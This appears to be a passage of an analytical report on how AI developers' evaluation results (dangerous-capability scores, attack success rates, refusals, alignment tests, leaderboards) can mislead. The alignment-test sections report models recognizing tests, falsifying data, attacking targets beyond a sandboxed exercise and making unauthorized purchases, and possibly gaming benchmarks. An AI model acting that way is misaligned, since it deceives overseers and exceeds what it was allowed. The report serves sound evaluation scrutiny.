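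Elicitation can be weak without bad faith. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure. Developers also publish inconvenient results. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels, and its own rules then required safeguards even for internal use.

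### Dangerous-capability tests

Two dangerous-capability results are comparable only if the safeguards were on in both tests or off in both, because refusals lower the score. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63.3%, equivalent to 38 right answers. OpenAI also published a figure of 90.0%, which counts 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86.4%. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, so Astra is below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

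How refusals are counted can also decide which company's model scores higher. On a virology test with images, Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. Anthropic reported 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 on what appears to be the same test, since both companies give the same average for human experts, 22.1%. Mythos is therefore about two points ahead of Astra, or five points behind if Astra's refusals count as correct.

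Developers can reduce the problem by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version they have not taught to refuse. But the helpful-only version isn't always the stronger one. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35 on a test of how mutations change a human protein, but they scored 0.42 and 0.45 respectively on a test of how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. McCaslin and colleagues noticed the same thing in an earlier OpenAI card and suggest that the extra training may degrade performance. Publishing both scores, as OpenAI did here, is safer than publishing either alone.

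A low score can also come from the way the test is set up. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model received five candidate molecules, only one of which would bind to the target. Picking one at random would be right 20% of the time, yet Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. OpenAI had not told the models how many of the five were right, so the scores may depend more on how many molecules they named than on what they knew about proteins. Both scores were well below the 30% that OpenAI had treated as a warning sign. OpenAI is retiring the test because of a separate fault, which let some trial versions of the model work out the number of right answers from a label in the test software.

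Scores also depend on the answer format. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology in 2025, it asked for one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, so it hid o3's nine-point gain on a test of a dangerous ability.

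Readers also need a human baseline, the score that people get on the same questions, to interpret a model's score. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. However, the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than Gemini had.

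Developers also choose which human score to use as a baseline. On the virology test, OpenAI's threshold is 31%, the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the 60 questions on hands-on knowledge, it used the most common expert answer to each question. A group's most common answers can be right far more often than a typical member's, so "above the expert baseline" is a stricter standard on the hands-on test than on the virology one.

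### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Like a benchmark score, it depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% over ten attempts and 87% over a hundred. Two developers with equally robust models could therefore honestly report 2% and 87% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed a hundred.

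An attack success rate of 2% per attempt is realistic. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured how well OpenAI's models resist prompt injection, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those figures would correspond to success rates of 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt.

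Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attack always succeeds in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. A hundred attempts at each scenario would then succeed in the same 2% as a single attempt. When scenarios differ in difficulty, simple repetition always succeeds less often than the formula predicts from the average rate, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often.

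Converting a per-query attack success rate into a rate over several attempts can give badly wrong results. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, which counted success per query, the older model resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so attacks succeeded 3.77% and 0.21% of the time. Over 15 independent attempts, those success rates would become 43.8% and 3.1%, but Gray Swan's figures are 27.0% and 8.5%. The conversion therefore overstates the older model's weakness and understates Astra's. Attacks became 18 times less likely to succeed in OpenAI's test, compared with about three times less likely in Gray Swan's.

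The choice of attacker may explain part of that difference. OpenAI's internal attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used in training Astra, and a model should do better against an attacker it was trained against. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, from an attacker it had kept out of training. That is a fairer test, and another developer's figure would be comparable only if that developer had done the same.

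The choice of attacks can also favor newer models. OpenAI's attackers wrote those jailbreaks against past GPT models, and OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores are to be expected. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of 10,000 prompts, and their failures are independent. A test of only the 500 prompts that defeated the older model would score it at 0% and the newer one at about 95%, although the two are equally robust.

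Safety results also depend on whether safeguards are on during testing. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the filters that protect it in real use, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on. A company that tested only its full product would probably report a much lower attack success rate than one that tested only its bare model.

### Refusal rates

A model can refuse every harmful request by refusing everything, so its refusal rate needs to be reported alongside its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it turns down. If two models each refuse 98% of harmful requests, but one refuses 1% of harmless requests and the other 20%, the first is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

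When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it said that the model's safeguards blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's, as Help Net Security reports. The filters may have become more accurate or more lenient. Anthropic says they are as robust as before, but to check that, a reader would also need to know how many harmful requests got through each version.

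OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both. For its main measure, OpenAI counts a response as safe if the response does not break its policies, so a model can pass by giving only the harmless part of an answer. A developer that counted outright refusals would mark the same response as a failure. Each company also writes its own policies, so a response that one forbids may be acceptable to another.

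The choice of prompts can affect a safety score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI built its main prompt set from difficult real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also advises against comparing scores across its own cards, because its policies, graders and data change. For the Astra card, it published new scores for older models, in some cases testing later versions of those models than the ones it had launched. To compare two companies' models, someone has to give both the same prompts, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's models, and then decide whose policy to apply.

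### Alignment tests and test awareness

An alignment test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Models increasingly recognize tests, and developers usually detect this by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same effort level. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. OpenAI, which published these figures, compares a test the model recognizes to one it saw in training.

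Two models with the same measured rate of misconduct may differ in how often they recognized that they were being tested. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognizes the test and m its measured rate of misconduct across all runs. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognizes the test, and its rate of misconduct in the other runs is m / (1 − a).

In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognized the test in half its runs and falsified nothing in those, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%. For that rate to match Sol's, Astra would have had to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs. It wrote that it recognized the test too rarely to explain the gap. But a model can recognize a test without writing so, and thezvi believes that Astra often does. Apollo, which had three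 days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Astra's output mentioned suspicion of a test in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's output mentioned it, the fall was about 57%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the suspicions that the models wrote down, but the exclusion couldn't remove tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing so.

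Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In its reasoning, it often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The test exaggerates the danger if Astra attacks such targets only when it rightly judges that the setting is simulated, but the institute does not yet know whether this is the case.

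Small differences in instructions also have a large effect on these tests. When the institute stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the number fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, without the standard instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Astra's lead shrank from 15.4 points to 5.0.

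Even a measured rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is about 3% for 100 runs and 0.015% for 20,000.

Developers may also train models on situations that resemble the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to game the benchmarks. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by writing some tests after Astra's training had ended. In one of these, Sol tried to work around a warning 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra. Writing a test after training ends rules out training on its exact contents, but a model may still recognize it as a test.

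GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and takes the similar scores as a sign that the situation is getting worse.

### Risk levels that each company defines

Companies summarize their dangerous-capability results as risk levels, which look easier to compare than scores. OpenAI's levels come from its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company has two levels for biological and chemical weapons.

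| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | CB-1: could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon |
| Upper level | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a person | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon |
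| How the company decides | Compares test scores with "indicative thresholds", then makes a judgment | Weighs the evidence as a whole, without a formula |
| Verdict in November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra is High | Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 |

The lower levels are similar, but the upper ones differ. A model that makes experts much faster but can't replace them could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fall short of CB-2. Mythos 5.2 shows some signs of this. Anthropic had teams of specialists work with it on two difficult tasks, and thezvi quotes the results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still judged novelty poorly. OpenAI might well have reached the same verdict as Anthropic,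 but under a different definition.

A company's rule for combining tests can also change the level it assigns a model. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level, and GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold on three of them when refusals counted as successes. On the fourth, which involves finding errors in published laboratory methods, it scored 45.4% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. A company that required a model to pass all four tests would have rated it below High on the same scores. For three of its four current Critical tests, OpenAI set preliminary thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says setting them was difficult.

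Anthropic has moved further from numerical thresholds. Since February 2026, its policy has put less weight on whether a test rules a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single score captures, but it does not give outsiders the clear threshold that thezvi asked for.

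In November 2026 the two companies also reached different verdicts on whether their models could speed up AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, making it the company's first publicly released model with that rating. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its corresponding threshold. thezvi disputed Anthropic's decision, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. That estimate was for a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. The verdicts don't establish that OpenAI's model is better at AI research, because each company used its own definition.

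### What developers disclose about these tests

Readers could allow for some of these differences if developers described their tests fully. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, is a checklist for doing so. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to, what scores would indicate danger, and a sample question (3 criteria)
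- the number and format of the questions, and who or what graded the answers (9)
- the version of the model, its safeguards and the elicitation (3)
- average scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions (3)
- the human baseline, or a reason for not having one (5)
- the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any disagreement about it (5)

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some apply only if people graded the answers, others apply only if a model did, and the human-baseline criteria depend on whether the test has a human baseline. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can score well if it is fully described.

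Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19. The reports were among the most detailed available at the time. The researchers scored the reporting on most of the tests independently, settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object. They accept that others could reasonably score some items differently.

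Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each partly met by at least one company, so each company could have improved by copying the others. For the virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the companies met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions only as covering biological weapons and steps in making them, so a reader can't tell whether a model needed to recall facts or to plan.

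Developers may leave these gaps because a sample question could reveal something dangerous or leak into training data, and because details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out part of a question, and that publishing one example carries little risk of contamination. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also found poor disclosure when it scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers. Thirteen contained nothing on the testers' access and resources, a category that includes whether the safeguards were on.

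The biology chapter of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, is better than the 2025 reports in several respects by the same criteria. OpenAI gives the number of questions, the format and a human baseline for all four High-level tests. It now uses SecureBio's harder format for the virology questions, which corrects the problem with the o3 result. It also publishes scores with and without an adjustment for refusals, and identifies which tests it ran on a helpful-only model.

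OpenAI has made clear progress on one of the three items that all the 2025 reports lacked. It now gives each threshold and says which ones the model crossed, though not how many the model would have to cross to change the rating. The chapter still has no sample questions with answers. OpenAI says only that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and lists the model's tools for some of the Critical-level tests. It does not say who or what graded the two High-level tests with open-ended answers. Another developer could not repeat these tests closely enough to know whether a lower score meant a less dangerous model.

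## Which results are published and which are left out

Developers can mislead readers with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. If each developer publishes only the ten that its own model won, both announcements will show the developer's model ahead on every benchmark. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. A developer that skips a test because it costs too much is not reporting selectively, though readers see the same gap in its results.

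Some forms of selective reporting are much easier to detect than others.

| What the developer chooses | Example | What a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Publishing only the tests on which the model leads | A test that has disappeared since the last release, or that most rivals report; not a test that the developer ran and never mentioned |
| Model variant | Testing many versions and publishing the best score | Usually nothing, unless the released model scores differently when outsiders test it |
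| Run or setting | Publishing the best of several runs, or the most favorable effort level | The setting, if the developer states it; not the discarded runs |
| Comparison models | Leaving a strong rival out of the table | The omission, since readers know which rivals exist |
| Date | Publishing a safety result weeks after release | The delay |
| Silence | Publishing no result | The gap, but not whether the developer ran the test |

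### Choosing the benchmarks

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, four Chinese companies, the French company Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The announcements for 112 of the 139 releases mentioned at least one benchmark.

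The developers named 231 benchmarks in total, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequent benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5%. If each announcement had included AIME independently of the others, two picked at random would both have included it only about 22% of the time. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the most popular benchmark among Western developers but the eighth most popular among Chinese ones.

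Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two developers' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing programming with science questions.

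Developers continued to cite Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, after criticism of its answers. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report.

These figures measure how little the announcements overlap, but they don't prove selective reporting. The study covers models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and these need different tests. The researchers could not see withheld results, so their data can't show whether a developer left out a benchmark because the score was bad. They also excluded system cards, which usually contain many more results than announcements, so a benchmark that only one developer advertised may appear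 in several others' cards.

In one respect, the figures overstate how comparable results are, because Baack and colleagues counted different versions of a score as one benchmark unless the test itself worked in a fundamentally different way. For example, two developers that both mention AIME 2025 count as sharing a benchmark even if one gave its model a single attempt and the other took the most common of 64 answers.

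### Choosing among variants: Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the Arena's scale, and ignoring ties, the probability that model A beats model B is

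P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta had earned that score with a different version, which was optimized for conversation. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd on April 12, but that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

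Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is probably not firsthand, since he also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

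Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also identified 27 private Meta variants on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could enter a variant under an anonymous label, see how it scored and withdraw it without publishing the result.

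The researchers tested how many places a developer could gain by publishing only the higher of two scores. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that Arena users write. The researchers trained models on different amounts of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This suggests developers can train a model to do well on the Arena without making it much better in general.

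Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this. The Arena's operators rejected most of the researchers' conclusions. They replied that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. They said the difference between the two identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because the margins of error overlapped. The operators added that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so gains on it do not show what would happen in live voting. They also argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model.

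### How much luck adds to the best of 27

A developer can gain from choosing the highest of several scores even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose that N variants have the same true level μ, and that each measured score differs from μ by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is

μ + m(N) × σ

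where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants is therefore expected to score about two standard deviations of measurement noise above its true level.

On the Arena, σ is about 347/√n points for a model that has received n votes against evenly matched opponents with known scores. The Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, which gives a σ of about 11 points and an expected bonus of 22 points for the best of 27. After 3,000 votes the bonus falls to about 13 points. For 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, this simple formula gives a bonus of 14 points, while the operators estimated about 11.

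Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect, describing a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The operators have the better argument about the size of the gain from luck alone, because a 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the noise left after 1,000 votes.

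A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but it can still change a model's rank. The two identical copies scored 17 points apart, with four models between them, so a lucky score could move a model up several places without any improvement.

In practice variants are not equally good. If their true levels also vary, with standard deviation τ, the highest measured score is expected to exceed the average variant's level by

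m(N) × √(σ² + τ²)

A fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that gain is real, and the rest is luck. With 27 variants, a σ of 11 and a τ of 20, the winner would score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points would reflect a better model, and the other 11 would disappear when new users voted.

The dispute is partly about how to interpret those 35 points, which the operators see as evidence that private testing works as intended. The gain came from 27 attempts to please Arena voters, so a leaderboard that shows the result next to a rival's only attempt does not compare the two developers on equal terms. Users also benefit only if the developer releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can work out how much Meta gained, because the private scores remain unpublished.

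### What the operators changed

After the study appeared, the operators promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the rules of April 30, 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before release stays preliminary until enough new votes come in, however many models the developer tested. A developer that wants a model listed before its official release must confirm in writing that the version on the Arena is identical to the one it will release. Arena will not stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

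These rules deal with lucky scores and with substitutions like Meta's, but they do not end private selection. The latest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants before release, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Without either measure, a reader who sees a high score still doesn't know how many variants the developer tried.

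### Choosing the run

The same calculation applies to a developer that runs one model several times and publishes the best run. The model in the earlier example solves half of a benchmark's problems 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so its true score is 55%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the model's score would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between runs, and the best of five runs would average 7.5 points above its true score. On a benchmark of 500 problems, publishing the best of five runs would add less than two points.

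Choosing which run to report can therefore raise a developer's score especially far on the benchmark that developers mentioned most often in 2025. A developer that averages its runs, as Anthropic did in most cases for the Fable 5.1 card, can expect no gain from luck. Readers can tell that a developer averaged its runs only if it states how many there were and how it combined them.

### Publishing late or not at all

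In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine models (1.1% of the total) had a result by launch. The other 22 results came out later, so the first users of those models had to decide whether to rely on them without seeing the results.

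SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding on a subject such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a statement that the developer had tested the model or trained it to be safe. It also did not apply a flagship model's results to other sizes of that model, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

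The treatment of sizes can greatly affect the percentage. A company that tests its flagship thoroughly and releases it in eight sizes would score 12.5%, while a company that tests and releases a single size would score 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against turning the companies' percentages into a safety ranking. (Baack and colleagues avoided a similar problem by treating all sizes of a model as one release in their analysis.)

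The 3.6% also can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. SemiAnalysis did find that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results in all three areas. But the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at the American developers xAI and Meta as well as at China's Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

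Developers also publish little about their models' effects on society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources from after release, most of them by third parties. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
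- privacy
- financial costs
- the labor of data workers and content moderators

The researchers scored each source's treatment of a subject from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for a detailed one. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. Part of that gap arises because the researchers searched for third-party work on each subject, so the work they found covered it, whereas a developer's report received a zero for every subject it left out. The averages are therefore better evidence that developers omit these subjects from their reports than that they test them carelessly.

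Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and 1 or 0 for every later model in the comparison. Its environmental reporting still scored 3 for Llama 4, even though such reporting declined across the industry after 2023. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they can't measure the electricity a company used in training or count the workers it hired to label data. Only 12% of developers' reports covered that labor, and third parties could add little.

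### When a missing result suggests a bad one

A simple economic argument supports assuming the worst about a missing result. The developer with the best result has good reason to publish it. Readers then know that the unpublished results are worse, so the developer with the second-best result publishes too, and so on until only the worst result is unpublished. Economists call this process unraveling. It happens only if readers know that each developer has a result, publishing takes almost no money or effort, and no rule or need for secrecy prevents it.

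How much to infer from silence depends on how often the developer publishes good results. Let b be the probability, before any news, that a result is bad. Let g be the probability that the developer publishes a good result and h the probability that it publishes a bad one. Then

P(bad | missing) = b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − g)]

Suppose that b, the share of results that are bad, is 30%. If a developer publishes 95% of its good results and 50% of its bad ones, a missing result has an 81% probability of being bad. If it publishes 4% of its good results and 2% of its bad ones, the probability is still about 30%. Both developers are about twice as likely to publish a good result as a bad one, but readers learn almost nothing from the second developer's missing results because it leaves out nearly all of its results, good or bad.

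Most of the Chinese developers in the SemiAnalysis count resemble the second case, and they may have run tests without publishing the results. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that Chinese developers must run a battery of tests and submit them, though most of this work concerns political and social content. Official rules can also move information out of public view. According to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai removed a public list of security flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

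Developers give several reasons for not publishing some results. Reuel and colleagues interviewed staff at companies and nonprofits anonymously in September 2025. One said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", which supports the suspicion that companies withhold bad results. Another said that their company downplays bias because of the political climate, which could lead it to withhold good results as well as bad ones. Others said that no adequate tests exist for some kinds of bias and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. On energy use, one said that companies renting computing power may not be able to find out where the data center is. The interviews weren't meant to be representative, so they show that these reasons exist but not how common each one is.

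Some of these explanations are easier to rule out when a developer stops reporting something it used to report. Meta described in detail how it measured bias in Llama 2, so lack of a method isn't a plausible reason for leaving out bias results later. The test may have become outdated, or management may have lost interest. An omission is also more suspicious if the test is public and cheap to run and most rivals still report their results on it.

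A missing result is weaker evidence of a bad score if the developer gave a reason for the omission in advance. Before it had results for later models, Anthropic announced that it would drop its DNA-screening test, so the test's absence from a later card is poor evidence of a bad score. The blank cells for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Fable 5.1 card are also weak evidence, since Anthropic may have found no public figure to copy.

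If a developer tests 27 private variants on Arena and publishes only the highest score, readers know that the other 26 scored no higher, but they can't tell from the published score how much lower those were.

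## What happens when someone else runs the test

When a third party reruns a developer's test, the model stays the same and the setup changes. If the developer publishes S(A, t) and the outside tester gets S(A, v), the gap between them is

S(A, t) − S(A, v)

If an outside tester really has the same model as the developer, any gap between their scores comes from chance or from differences in how they ran the test. A gap alone doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated, since the developer may have used a better scaffold and said so. Gaps affect a ranking only if they differ between developers. If every company's figure were two points too high, the order would still be right.

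### Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it chose the model released between 2023 and 2025 that had scored highest in those runs. Most of the developers' figures came from their release papers, blog posts and online documentation. Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed, which left seven self-reported scores.

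| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large (third-party figure) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

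For each model, Epoch ran a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error:

z = (reported score − Epoch's score) / standard error

By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The values here ranged from −1.0 to 1.0, so none of the gaps was significant. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores are close to its own and that systematic overestimation seems rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

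Both columns put the eight models in the same order, which supports ranking models by self-reported GPQA scores. Llama 4 Maverick's two scores were within three points of each other, even though its advertised Arena score belonged to a different version.

### Why a non-significant gap is weaker than agreement

Epoch's test could detect only large gaps. Its standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. If a developer's score were 3 points too high and the standard error were 2.6, the test would detect the gap only about one time in five.

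To show that two scores agree, a tester has to choose in advance the largest gap that counts as agreement, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. For GPT-5, the 95% interval runs from −3.1 to +5.5 points, so Epoch's data are consistent with OpenAI's figure being three points too low or five too high. If agreement means "within three points", it can't be shown for any of the eight models, because even the narrowest interval, Grok 4's, extends 3.9 points on either side of the measured gap.

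Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap for the seven is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.9 to +3.1 points, so developers' scores may be slightly higher in general, or there may be no general difference.

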